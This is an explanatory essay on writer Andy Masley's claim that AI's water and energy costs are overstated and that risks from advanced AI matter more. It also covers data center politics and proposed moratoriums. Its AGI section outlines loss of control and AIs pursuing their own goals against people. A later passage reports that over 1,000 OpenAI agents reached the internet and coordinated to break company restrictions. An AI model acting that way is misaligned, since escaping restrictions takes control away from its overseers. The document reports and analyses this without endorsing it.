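# Andy Masley on environmental objections to AI and the AI risks he thinks matter more

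## What does Andy Masley say about AI's environmental costs?

Andy Masley is an American writer who argues that the environmental case against using AI is weak and that other questions about AI, above all the risks from very advanced systems, matter far more. He studied philosophy and physics at Clark University in Massachusetts, taught high school physics for seven years, and then ran the effective altruism network in Washington, DC, for four years. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort or money does the most good. Masley came to its ideas through the philosopher Peter Singer in 2009 and to the movement itself through the philosopher Derek Parfit in 2013. He now writes full time on a one-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grant supports public writing on AI, public policy and other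 topics, and Masley says it doesn't oblige him to take any particular view.

Masley's work covers both AI safety and data centers, which are usually discussed separately. AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from AI systems, especially very capable future ones. A data center is a very large building full of computers that people use over the internet. AI companies use data centers to create models, which is called training, and to run the finished models for users, which is called deployment.

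In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Masley explains how he came to write about AI's environmental costs. When he mentioned at parties that he used ChatGPT, strangers told him it was terrible for the planet, usually saying that a prompt took ten times the energy of a Google search. Masley thought ten Google searches used a tiny amount of energy. In January 2025 he explained his reasoning on his blog, which had about 50 loyal readers, most of them friends. Within a day or two, the post had spread far beyond them.

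That post, *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, mainly argues that the ratio between two tiny quantities doesn't show whether either one matters. A digital clock draws about a million times as much power as an analog watch, yet nobody gives up digital clocks for the climate. Masley instead weighs how much an activity adds to a person's total against how useful it is. He likewise divides the alarming totals for ChatGPT by its number of users. At the time, ChatGPT used as much energy as 20,000 American households, roughly the number in Barnstable, Massachusetts, and answered a billion messages a day.

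### What a prompt adds to one person's footprint

Masley's best-known estimate is that it takes about 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts to raise a person's footprint by 1%. He gave no time period in the Carnegie interview, but in December he clarified in *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (Mounk, 2026) that he means 200 to 1,000 prompts every day, and that the 1% is a share of carbon emissions. For water, he puts the number in the thousands per day.

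Sending 200 to 1,000 prompts a day would add 1% to a person's carbon emissions, so sending 20 a day adds between 0.02% and 0.1%.

The lower figure can be derived from Masley's cheat sheet, a companion to the first post. He assumes that an average prompt uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, including cooling and idle chips, which is about what a microwave uses in one second. After accounting for a share of training, chip manufacture and the dirtier-than-average power that data centers use, he gets a total of 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt. The average American emits about 150,000 times that in a day. One percent of those daily emissions equals 1,500 prompts, which he rounds down to 1,000. For water, he assumes 2 milliliters per prompt, most of it lost at power plants, and a daily footprint of 1,600 liters, which includes the water used to produce a person's food, goods and electricity.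 One percent of that footprint is 16 liters, or 8,000 prompts.

All of these estimates have wide error bars. Masley looks for the range on which several sources converge, and he likes to defer to EcoLogits, an organization that is more critical of AI's resource use than he is. He later noted that his first post had assumed about ten times too much energy per prompt, an error that worked against his conclusion. Even if today's estimates were ten times too low, the person with 20 prompts a day would add at most 1%.

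The per-prompt figure doesn't describe the energy use of a programmer who keeps forty agents busy all day. Agents are AI programs that carry out longer tasks on their own, and Masley told Mounk that they now account for most of AI's energy use. His first post also made an exception for AI video, which he said he would avoid on environmental grounds. For people who mostly type questions into a chatbot, any error in the arithmetic looks too small to matter, but the figure leaves open the environmental impact of heavy agent use.

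### From prompts to data centers

For a few months, Masley assumed that critics were wrong about prompts but right about data centers, because a building that handles a huge number of tiny tasks could plausibly do real damage to the area around it. He changed his mind after he started reading the coverage closely in April or May of 2025. He kept finding figures like millions of gallons of water or some number of gigawatts, with no comparison to show whether that was a lot for an industry.

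Masley gained wide notice by challenging a claim in *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's bestselling book about OpenAI. Hao described a community in Chile fighting a data center that would use a thousand times as much water as its city of 88,000 people. Masley didn't believe any building used that much. He divided the book's figure for the city's water use by its population and found that residents would have been living on almost no water. The city records its water in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters, but Hao had received the figure as if it were in liters. She had also calculated the data center's annual use as if it would draw its legal maximum every second of the year, which Masley estimated had inflated the result another four or five times. Hao confirmed the unit error with her sources and had her publisher issue a correction.

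With both problems fixed, the data center would use about 10 to 20% as much water as the city. That is a substantial amount, and Masley doesn't claim otherwise. He also says he doesn't know how data centers affect water in many other countries. The episode is good evidence that a claim wrong by a factor of a thousand could remain in a prominent book until a blogger checked the arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence that the people in Chile had no reason to object.

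### Water in the whole country and in one town

Masley says US data centers accounted for about 0.2% of the freshwater the country consumed in 2023. Water counts as consumed if it evaporates or otherwise doesn't return to its source. The figure covers all data centers, including those that run the ordinary internet, so AI's share was smaller.

The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*, a 2026 white paper for water advocates and their funders, gives a larger count. It puts data centers' direct water consumption, mostly for cooling, at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an analysis in which generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023. The total of about 230 billion gallons is a little under 0.5% of US freshwater consumption, which is very roughly 130 billion gallons a day, or 47 trillion a year. Direct use alone is about 0.04%.

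Masley's 0.2% corresponds to some 95 billion gallons, far more than the cooling water, so it must also include some of the water used to generate the electricity, though less than higher estimates do. The likely reason is a disagreement over how much water to attribute to each unit of power. Most American power plants heat water to spin turbines and lose some of it, but reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams also lose a great deal to evaporation, and analysts differ on whether to attribute that loss to electricity users. In his cheat sheet, Masley roughly halves the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of 4.35 liters per kilowatt-hour because he finds some of its assumptions odd. He pays $300 to anyone who finds a significant error in his work, but his terms expressly exclude disputes about what counts as "using" water, on which he thinks reasonable people land at both extremes.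 That seems fair, though the choice changes the national total by a factor of more than two.

Neither total is evidence that data centers are draining the country's water supply. Their direct use is growing fast, and the Water Foundation cites projections that it will reach 60 to 110 billion gallons a year by 2030, at least three times the present amount. Even the top of that range would be less than a quarter of one percent of the water the country consumes now.

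The objection that still holds concerns local water supplies. Since 2022, two-thirds of new data center construction has gone into areas already under high water stress. Municipal systems supply 97% of the water, and residents may have to pay when those systems need costly upgrades to meet demand. The larger national count of 211 billion gallons adds little to this objection, because most of that water evaporates at power plants and dams that may be far from the data center. The objection rests on the smaller figure for direct use, and because that use is concentrated in a few towns, the national percentage doesn't show how much it strains local supplies.

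Masley argues that a town should compare a data center with the other industries that use or might use the same water. In his view, a city planner learns very little from hearing that a project needs two million gallons a day, but can make a decision on hearing that it needs 2% of the region's water, about as much as the golf course. His favorite example is Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data center capacity than anywhere else in the world. By his figures, data centers use about 10% of the county's water and 3% of its land, and bring in around $1.3 billion a year, roughly half of the tax base.

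The comparison with factories works well against the complaint that the quantities are shocking. It works less well in places already short of water, where a new factory would also be a problem. Masley accepts that data centers use a very large fraction of regional water in a few places, but he would treat those cases as ordinary trade-offs between water and revenue. He points out that many American water systems suffer more from old pipes than from water shortages, so a large, rich customer can help pay for repairs. Whether it does depends on the contract, and Loudoun, one of the wealthiest counties in the country, is probably not the best guide to what a small town can negotiate.

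### The harms he concedes

Masley agrees with critics that some data centers have done real damage. The worst case he names is the Memphis site of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He thinks the site added an unacceptable amount of air pollution to poor neighborhoods that already had too much and lacked the political power to resist. In a post of 25 August 2026, he called this one of the biggest real problems of any data center from the last few years.

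Masley takes complaints about data center noise more seriously than most other environmental objections to AI. In Ashburn, Virginia, a data center's gas turbines produce constant noise for the people living nearby. A low hum that never stops can be below the legal limit and still make a home miserable, and city planners have told him they are bad at regulating it.

Masley knows of one American case in which data centers added to residents' water bills. In Georgia, they brought forward the need for a new treatment plant by a few years, and residents paid for the earlier start. The Water Foundation warns about the same mechanism.

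Masley is less sure about electricity bills. He rejects the often-repeated claim that data centers raise prices by as much as 267%, because that figure reflects a rate households don't pay. He also cites Lawrence Berkeley research in which the states with the most new data center load had some of the smallest increases in residential prices. This correlation doesn't show that data centers keep bills down, since state averages can hide local increases and developers look for places where power is already cheap. Masley concedes that data centers have raised bills a little in some regions.

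### Two meanings of "distraction"

Masley has called environmental worry about AI a distraction since his first post, but his argument has changed. In January 2025 he was concerned with the climate movement. He argued that worrying about prompts takes up time people could spend on clean energy, and compared it to campaigning for people to hang their clothes out to dry when they could be switching to green heating. In both the post and the cheat sheet, he set aside the risks from advanced AI as a separate matter.

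Masley later wrote that environmental objections also hinder attention to those risks. He makes this claim mainly in a long blog post from about the end of August 2026 (the "AI safety essay" below), which discusses how the data center backlash affects AI safety. The backlash is the public and political opposition to new data centers in the United States, which grew sharply in 2025 and 2026. Masley concludes that it is "neutral to somewhat negative" for AI safety, but he describes his opinions in the essay as "not-super-confident" and more speculative than his usual writing.

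He says in the essay that AI safety was among his motives from the start. He kept meeting people who refused to try a chatbot because of the environment, and he thought that watching the models improve was the easiest way to start taking the risks seriously. The 2025 post supports his account a little, since he mentioned there that much of his job was making people worry more about AI in other areas. But his claim about the climate and his claim about how people come to take AI risks seriously need different evidence. If a prompt adds next to nothing to a person's emissions, then giving up prompts is a poor way to help the climate, and the arithmetic mostly establishes this. Even if the arithmetic is exactly right, it doesn't show whether someone who stopped worrying about water would start worrying about advanced AI.

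## Which AI concerns does he think matter more, and why?

Masley writes on his blog's About page that broader questions about AI "ultimately matter incredibly more" than its environmental impact. He expects the debate to move toward economics, war, philosophy of mind and advanced AI as the models improve. He gives his reasons in the AI safety essay.

### Why he takes AGI seriously

Masley starts from the claim that nothing about the human brain is magical. He argues that evolution, a physical process, produced human intelligence, so humans are intelligent biological machines. Their existence therefore proves that machines can be intelligent. He thinks a machine that can outthink people should sound about as normal as one that can outlift them.

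Masley then argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do most or all of what the human mind can do, is likely within his lifetime. He admits that this definition is very fuzzy, but says the same is true of the definition of the Industrial Revolution, which he still considers the main story on Earth over the past 250 years.

Masley argues about timing by comparing two periods of about 80 years. One person could have lived to see both the start of the American Civil War and the dropping of the atomic bomb. About as much time passed between the unveiling of ENIAC, the first programmable electronic general-purpose computer, and the US government ordering the AI company Anthropic to cut off access to two models because of their cybersecurity capabilities. Masley finds it hard to imagine another 80 years of progress not producing AGI, even if current methods fall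 short.

Masley's last step is to argue that AGI could change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, because human intelligence has been the main force shaping the planet for about 10,000 years and AGI would suddenly and massively increase the supply of intelligence. He agrees with the objection that societies, rather than individual minds, shaped the planet, but replies that AIs can also communicate, trade and form collectives. He concedes that predicting the results may be as hopeless as it would have been for hunter-gatherers to predict farming.

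The argument from the brain is strong evidence that AGI is possible, but it has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. The two 80-year periods show how much can change in a lifetime, but they aren't a forecast. This doesn't weaken the essay much, because Masley only asks readers to accept that AGI is reasonably likely within 100 years. It is a bigger problem for the worry he describes in his post on data center polling, that AI could be "incredibly dangerous incredibly soon." The essay doesn't show that the danger is soon, and in it Masley says he doesn't feel equipped to judge whether current methods will scale to AGI or whether it will take decades of further breakthroughs.

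### The four risks

Masley lists four main risks from AGI. One is malicious use, because he suggests that having hundreds of thousands of genius-level agents might be like having nuclear weapons. Another is a gradual loss of control, which could happen without anyone meaning harm. As AI moves further ahead of human intelligence, AI processes could come to govern society the way markets partly do now, as a force people get hints about but can't fully predict.

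AI could also enable an extreme concentration of power and lock in a totalitarian world government. Finally, AIs could develop goals of their own and override ours. Masley compares this to builders on a construction site, who have nothing against the ants there but don't change their plans for them.

He doesn't explain in the essay how AI would make a totalitarian government stable. *Conflicted on AI Politics*, a post by another effective altruist with similar worries, offers an explanation. Totalitarian surveillance and control have historically been hard to maintain because they relied on people, who are inefficient and sometimes have moral objections. A government that could use AI for that work would need the cooperation of fewer people.

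Masley gives no probability for any of the four risks. He thinks any of them could turn out to be nearly certain or impossible, because well-informed people still disagree about the underlying science, philosophy and economics. He hedges his claims about malicious use and gradual loss of control with "maybe" and "might." He is also unsure what would help with power concentration. He thinks data centers might be easier to govern if they were all in one country, but wonders whether that would itself concentrate power too much.

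He has said the most about why he doubts the risk from AIs with their own goals. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI's Energy & Water Demands*, a podcast interview from when he ran the Washington network, he says he is wary of the very specific philosophical arguments for this risk. He therefore leans toward a low "p(doom)," the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. But he thinks the world is very likely to get weird in potentially dangerous ways.

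Masley also told The Cognitive Revolution that he loves using chatbots. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks being very capable makes AI both useful now and dangerous later. He compares it to nuclear power, which he also likes despite its own small chance of disaster.

A reader who finds it far-fetched that machines would turn against people could still share his worry about governments or criminals using very capable AI. But all four risks depend on AI becoming very capable, so someone who rejects that premise has little reason to accept any of them.

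### Corporate power and jobs

Schneier and Sanders (2026) also think data centers get too much attention, but they mean something different by power concentration. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, they consider the local objections legitimate but worry that the focus on data centers obscures AI companies' wealth and political influence. They are concerned with what companies are doing now, whereas Masley is concerned with a government that might one day be impossible to remove.

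Masley shares some of the concern about companies. Speaking with Bateman for a Carnegie audience, he said he worries that AI labs "behave as if they have imperial ambitions." But he mentioned this only while explaining that he had no hostility to the rest of Karen Hao's book, and he didn't elaborate. He also doesn't say in the essay whether corporate influence is a step toward the totalitarian outcome he fears. It plausibly is, since a company that controlled the most capable AI would be well placed to take power or help someone else take it. If so, the evidence about how companies behave now is relevant to his long-term worry too.

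Masley has said little about AI's effect on jobs. In the essay, he suggests that AI safety advocates tell the public that worries about AI's "long-term effects on jobs and economic power" are real and important, then immediately turns to why advocates shouldn't agree with everything anti-AI. In his cheat sheet, he lists job loss among the possible objections to AI that he isn't addressing. In the Carnegie interview, he discusses the jobs data centers bring to towns but not the jobs AI might replace. AI-driven unemployment is an advertised topic of the video conversation *Chatting With Andy Masley*, so he has discussed it at least once. None of this amounts to a forecast of how many jobs AI will take, or a view on what governments should do about it.

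One possible reason for Masley's brevity comes from Holden Karnofsky, whose writing on AI he recommends. In *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI*, Karnofsky argues that people underestimate how capable AI would have to be to cause lasting mass unemployment. If AI replaced America's truck drivers, more than three million people would need new work, but they would find it, as workers have through centuries of automation. AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful and versatile to leave them with no other jobs to move to. Karnofsky thinks AI that could threaten humanity's existence might arrive soon after AI that capable, or even before it.

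If that is right, mass unemployment and the larger dangers would come at around the same time, and someone worried about both might reasonably start with the larger ones. Masley doesn't make this argument in the essay. It also applies only to lasting unemployment, and a driver who takes three years to find a worse job has a real problem even if the national unemployment rate recovers.

### Does he apply cause prioritization?

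Masley's ranking looks like cause prioritization, the effective altruist practice of ranking problems by their scale, how neglected they are, and how much extra effort would help (usually called tractability). A huge problem can rank low if thousands of people already work on it or if nobody knows how to make progress.

In October 2025, Masley wrote in *A few meta points on my posts on AI and the environment* that AI's environmental impact wasn't the most important problem and that he was writing about it because he seemed to have some influence there. In *A pause (for now) on AI and the environment posts*, he called prioritization a key tenet of effective altruism and wrote that most people get obsessed with the first way they find of having an impact and miss the chance to do much more good elsewhere. First on his list of better uses of his time was working out how seriously to take the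 argument that AI threatens human existence. He wrote that his p(doom) had always been "low but nonzero" and that he needed to see how justified that was.

That list shows he was confident that the question deserved more of his time than data centers did, though he hadn't settled the answer. This is reasonable if the stakes are high enough. If, for illustration, there were a 1% chance of AI killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and even a much smaller chance would outweigh most problems. This kind of calculation is weak because nobody knows the probability, and with stakes this large, almost any nonzero guess gives an enormous answer.

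Of the three tests, Masley argues at length only for scale in the essay. He says little about neglect, beyond recalling that people sneered at him for his worries about AI, which go back to 2016. He treats tractability as an open question, and whether people can do anything about the risks is one of the questions he wants people working on AI safety to answer. He seems happy to leave the detailed ranking to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers and whose problem profiles he considers some of the best writing on their topics. So he shares the conclusions of cause prioritization and uses its logic to decide what to write about, but these posts don't include a full comparison of his own.

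Effective altruists themselves argue about the two tests he skips, neglectedness and tractability. In the discussion of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 80,000 Hours profile on AI risk, one participant called AI safety "hugely neglected outside EA." That claim gets weaker as more people start to worry about AI. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a participant saw no clear evidence that the AI safety movement had improved AI's trajectory. The participant doubted that the movement deserved credit even for spreading the idea of dangerous superintelligence, since *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968.

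Ranking AGI first is also open to objection. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present and near-future effects of AI, takes long-term risks seriously but says AGI gets outsized attention while existing models already need urgent governance. Masley accuses environmental critics of a similar mistake, so he can't dismiss this kind of objection. His best reply is that his "broader questions" include war and economics, where questions about AI arise even before AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, similarly wants the movement to expand beyond traditional AI safety into neglected areas such as human power concentration.

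Masley's ranking is much easier to defend than a claim that AI risk is the world's most important problem. He is comparing AI's broader effects with the resources its data centers use, so he doesn't have to show that AI matters more than climate change as a whole. His *Mapping the AI and environment debate* (August 2025) even lists existential risk among the environmental questions about AI, on the grounds that environmental work aims for humanity and the Earth to survive and do well. A modest chance of a severe AI disaster is enough to rank AI risk above the use of a fraction of a percent of the nation's water. A town council deciding on a data center permit still has to consider the town's water, because it has no control over AGI.

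### Why he won't use false statistics to win allies

Effective altruism also shapes how Masley thinks people should argue. He says many people ask him why he doesn't go along with misconceptions about data centers for the sake of AI safety, since someone who hates data centers because of their water use might support restrictions on AI.

Masley answers with a thought experiment set in the 1930s. Scientists have discovered the neutron, and you realize that nuclear weapons could appear within a few decades. You don't know exactly how they will be dangerous or how countries will behave once they have them. If you use emotional tricks to spread your theory, people with other theories have just as much reason to do the same. The debate splits into hostile camps, and by the time the weapons arrive, everyone is too invested in their camp to adjust. Masley thinks society needs an open debate so that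 it can change its mind quickly, and that knowingly repeating false statistics about AI's water use damages that debate.

The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports him. Governments built the first bombs in secret, and most of the public argument came after 1945. Open debate may have helped countries manage the weapons later, but the period in his thought experiment isn't an example of that.

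Masley also argues, more practically, that people who warn about AGI need to protect their credibility because they are already asking the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction. Listeners know that people sometimes use extreme beliefs as an excuse to break ordinary rules, so advocates have to show that they still follow those rules, including not lying about simple facts. Masley recalls a panelist asking whether effective altruism was "just hopping on the AI bandwagon," which he calls the most painful sentence he heard last year. He wants to correct bad statistics partly so that people can tell AI safety apart from a general dislike of AI.

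He made a related point to The Cognitive Revolution using animal welfare, another of his causes. If he wanted to talk to someone about their chicken sandwich, he would talk about the chicken's life. Adding that the sandwich took more energy to make than tofu would dilute the point. He thinks a warning that AI could make surveillance far more effective is similarly weakened by adding that each use consumes a drop of water, because listeners notice when someone is using whatever argument is available.

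He also worries that bad statistics will attract the wrong people to AI safety. The field requires judgment under great uncertainty, and he thinks these recruits will be lazy about evidence and unwilling to question what they have heard. He doesn't want to shun anyone who once believed the water claims, since everyone has been fooled by something. To his knowledge, no AI safety group uses the false statistics to recruit, and nobody senior in the movement has asked him to keep quiet about them.

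These predictions about how audiences react are plausible, but Masley supports them only with anecdotes. One reader replied to the essay that it was hard to see public debate rewarding effective altruists for their honesty, since people make things up about them anyway. The moral argument doesn't depend on these predictions, because if it is wrong to manipulate people you respect, it is wrong even when it works. But that argument only requires AI safety advocates not to repeat false claims. To show that any of them should spend a year and a half correcting other people's false claims, Masley needs the claim about credibility to be true.

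Masley's political liberalism also supports this view. In *Toward environmental liberalism*, he objects to using the environment as an "illiberal cudgel" against one's enemies. He gave the Carnegie audience the example of Catholic environmentalists who conclude that Protestant churches waste a lot of energy and should close. The energy figures might be accurate, but the word "waste" depends on a religious judgment that Protestants don't share. He thinks many people do the same with AI when they call its energy use wasteful because they already believe AI is worthless.

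### Do his affiliation and funding bias him?

Some critics distrust Masley because of his ties to effective altruism. In *Oh I’m using more energy*, Doug Belshaw begins his reply to the cheat sheet by noting that Masley ran an effective altruism group and adding, "I could leave it there." He calls the movement part of a "tech bro cult," but then engages with the numbers.

For instance, Masley had estimated that the electricity for a prompt costs $0.00051, using his old assumption of 3 watt-hours. Belshaw responds that the average query costs $0.0036, seven times as much. At Masley's electricity price, that would buy about 21 watt-hours, 70 times the 0.3 he now assumes, so Belshaw's figure probably includes other costs of running the service. Belshaw's better point is that companies are adding AI to everything, so users can hardly avoid it, and that blaming users isn't the best strategy. Masley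 agrees about not blaming users, which was part of his own argument about prompts.

Masley has some financial ties, but they are limited. When a reader asked about conflicts of interest, he disclosed that an Anthropic employee sat on the board of his Washington group. He said the group received no direct money from Anthropic, that he felt no pressure to praise AI labs, and that seeming to defend them would have been a serious problem in his job. The terms of his current one-year grant rule out direct instructions from the funder, and he isn't its employee. But the funder may have chosen him because it already liked his views, and he may want the grant renewed.

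His bounty for errors, which started at $50 and is now $300, is a better safeguard for the arithmetic, as is his habit of correcting himself in public. In the polling post, he cited a survey in which support for a data center seemed to jump 31 points when voters learned that it would recycle its water. A reader pointed out that 31% was the share of people who had become more supportive, which doesn't show how much overall support rose, and Masley retracted the point.

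Bias could still affect his choice of comparisons. A writer can get every number right but always compare data centers with heavy water users such as golf courses. Readers can check for this by looking up figures for another industry or a drier county and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

They can't check his ranking of risks that way. It depends on guesses about future technology and on how much weight to give an unlikely catastrophe, and these are the subjects on which his friends, former job and funding are most likely to have influenced him. His $300 bounty covers wrong statistics and bad sources, but not arguments that he overrates a risk such as a totalitarian world government.

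Masley acknowledges this possible bias, writing in the essay that all its beliefs could be "downstream of my desire" to make the data center backlash fit conveniently with his views on AI safety. His low p(doom) is some evidence that he doesn't simply adopt his movement's most alarming views, though he told The Cognitive Revolution that he had never felt pressure in Washington to adopt them. But admitting a possible bias doesn't remove it, and the bias he describes concerns his judgment of how the backlash affects AI safety, where he has far less data than he has on water.

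## How could environmental objections draw attention away from AI risk?

Masley's view of the data center backlash is "neutral to somewhat negative," but in the AI safety essay he says he is "pretty deeply unsure" about it and warns that his reasons could all be "drastically wrong." Before he found the error in *Empire of AI*, he had decided to stop writing about data centers for a while, partly because he couldn't tell whether the work was helping or doing serious harm. He sees one benefit in the backlash, a chance for people in AI safety to talk with a much larger public, but he also describes four ways it could do damage.

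### Believing that AI is useless

Some critics think AI is dangerous because it is very capable, and others because it is stupid. Masley worries that the environmental argument pushes people toward believing it is stupid. Saying that a chatbot prompt harms the planet by wasting energy implies that the prompt achieves very little, and Masley finds it hard to see how a person could believe this and also believe that it does something shockingly powerful. The person's friends may reward the dismissive view and mock anyone who takes AI seriously. Someone in that position might never try a chatbot or watch the models improve, and would have little reason to listen to warnings about far more capable systems.

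Masley's evidence is mostly the people he kept meeting who avoided chatbots for environmental reasons, but the reason people give isn't always the real one. Someone who already dislikes AI companies, or fears losing work to them, will readily believe a bad statistic about water. Masley partly concedes this when he describes people who accept such rumors because they already see AI as a bad guy. Correcting the statistic probably wouldn't make those people any more interested in chatbots.

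People can also see AI as both wasteful and powerful, as they do private jets. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont seems to see it this way. In the findings of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, he quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In the next item, he complains that a Louisiana data center will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

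People can also learn what AI can do from the news. When Sanders announced another bill in September, he cited reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Someone who has never used a chatbot may learn more about the danger from such reports than from using one for everyday tasks for a month.

Masley's argument works best for people who were curious about AI and stayed away only out of concern for the climate. He has met some, but he doesn't estimate how many there are.

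### Moving data centers elsewhere

Many opponents of data centers want a moratorium, a temporary legal ban on building new ones. By March 2026, more than 100 American communities had passed a moratorium and 12 states were considering statewide versions, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

Masley expects local and state bans to do little to slow AI. Developers have huge amounts of capital, and a data center for training needs little more than power and empty land. The United States has plenty of empty land, and by his figures, all the data center buildings in 2028 will together cover about as much land as Disney World. Power is harder to find, but when one county rejects a project, others usually compete for it. He also thinks the big AI companies spend only a small part of their revenue countering the backlash,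 and takes this as a sign that they aren't very worried.

Some supporters of a moratorium agree that projects move when they meet local opposition. In *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, describes a data center project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, and uses the case to argue for a national ban.

Masley cites an estimate by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to show how little a state can do alone. Narayanan calculates that a one-year state ban on data centers would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. His estimate assumes that developers build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley considers that unrealistic, so he would expect an even shorter delay.

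The figure must rest on other assumptions too, because a simple calculation gives a much longer delay. Suppose a state would have hosted 2% of the new computing that AI companies were counting on that year, roughly the average share for one of fifty states. If progress depended entirely on new computing, losing that share would delay the companies by about 2% of a year, or 175 hours. A delay of only 5 or 10 hours assumes that about 95% of the lost computing wouldn't have contributed to progress. That could be reasonable if most of it would have served users, or if companies could make up the loss by moving other chips to research. But even the simple estimate is only about a week, so Masley's conclusion about an ordinary state doesn't depend on Narayanan's exact figure.

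Simultaneous bans in several large states could matter more, because developers would have fewer places to go. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) describes how Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators in August 2026 to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state had finished an audit. Texas has the land and power that developers turned away from other states would need. Masley writes that there would be enough land and power even if most states banned data centers. That may be true of the land, but finding a new site with enough power could still take a long time.

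Masley also claims that bans restrict deployment much more than training. Frontier training, which produces the most advanced models, happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, most of them far from neighbors who object. He knows of no local ban that has blocked one. Bans would therefore make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the most capable models kept improving. Masley thinks this would be bad for safety because the public would know even less about what the newest models can do.

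An obvious reply is that deployment pays for training, because AI companies can spend what they earn from their finished models on building the next ones. A shortage of computing for users can be a problem for these companies. When Anthropic turned to Elon Musk for more computing in May, it said the extra capacity would help serve subscribers who had been complaining about usage limits, according to Fortune's *Big Tech will spend nearly 700 billion on AI this year* (2026). If bans made computing scarcer, companies would have to choose between serving their customers and training their next models.

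But current revenue covers only part of the cost. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Even if all that revenue went into infrastructure, nearly half the money would have to come from other sources, such as investors. This only partly weakens the reply, because investors pay now in the hope that deployment will be profitable later. MacCarthy and Klaus argue that AI stocks were already falling before the November elections because investors doubted that revenue would ever match the spending. Widespread bans could add to those doubts and eventually leave less money for training.

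The reply doesn't work for a single county's ban, since the lost income would be tiny. Companies short of capacity can also raise prices or move chips from deployment to training. Masley's argument about local bans is therefore strong, but his claim that restrictions on new data centers leave training "mostly unaffected" is weaker, at least if the restrictions spread to much of the country and last for years.

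### Getting credit for being tough on AI

Masley asks readers to imagine two candidates. One wants heavy regulation of the AI industry to prevent catastrophes, and the other wants to ban data centers. He fears that voters would see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who supported a data center moratorium would then get credit for acting on AI, and anyone who later proposed rules for the models would seem to want an unnecessary second AI bill. The argument depends on voters paying too little attention to AI to tell the two policies apart. Masley says of this worry, "This one I really don't know about."

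The November 2026 midterm elections support the first part of the argument, that opposing data centers wins votes. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. Krueger, an AI researcher who wants to pause AI development, also notes that Gina Hinojosa unseated Abbott in Texas after focusing on an immediate moratorium. In New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte also called for one and won reelection. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) describes a Newsweek analysis which found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center construction were the most likely to lose their seats. Democrats won by a wide margin, so some of those lawmakers may have lost mainly because of their party.

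The second part, that credit for a moratorium reduces the demand for other rules, is much harder to support, and Sanders's example doesn't fit it well. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium act, which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers across the country. The ban would last until Congress passed laws requiring the government to review and approve AI products before their release and ensuring that the economic gains from AI benefit workers. The laws would also have to prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and let nearby communities reject them.

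So the bill makes rules on AI models a condition for ending the moratorium, rather than offering the moratorium in their place. This would give companies that want to build a reason to accept the rules.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition would probably cover much of what Masley means by AGI. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

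Sanders's conduct shows that a politician can campaign for a moratorium and still want strict rules on the models, but not whether voters would reward both. Sanders has spent decades attacking large corporations and holds a safe seat, so he can propose a superintelligence ban whether or not many voters have asked for one. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, which suggests that he wasn't typical. Masley's worry is about what happens after a moratorium passes. Testing it would require finding out whether voters cared less about a candidate's position on advanced AI once they had their moratorium.

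Masley's worry applies better to other supporters of a moratorium. At a press conference in November, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine argued for one by saying that data centers raise costs, strain the grid and pollute air and water (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Pingree supported the same bill as Sanders, including its rule on approving AI products. But a voter who heard just her argument might be satisfied with a law that dealt only with electricity and pollution. If Congress had to drop some of the bill's conditions to pass it, the rule on AI products could be one of the first it cut.

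The Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a national moratorium in the same month, soon after his party's losses. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the AI executive Jason Williamson says Republicans need "some wins over the next two years" and that this kind of legislation would be one of them. Williamson isn't speaking for Hawley, but this is the sort of political calculation Masley fears.

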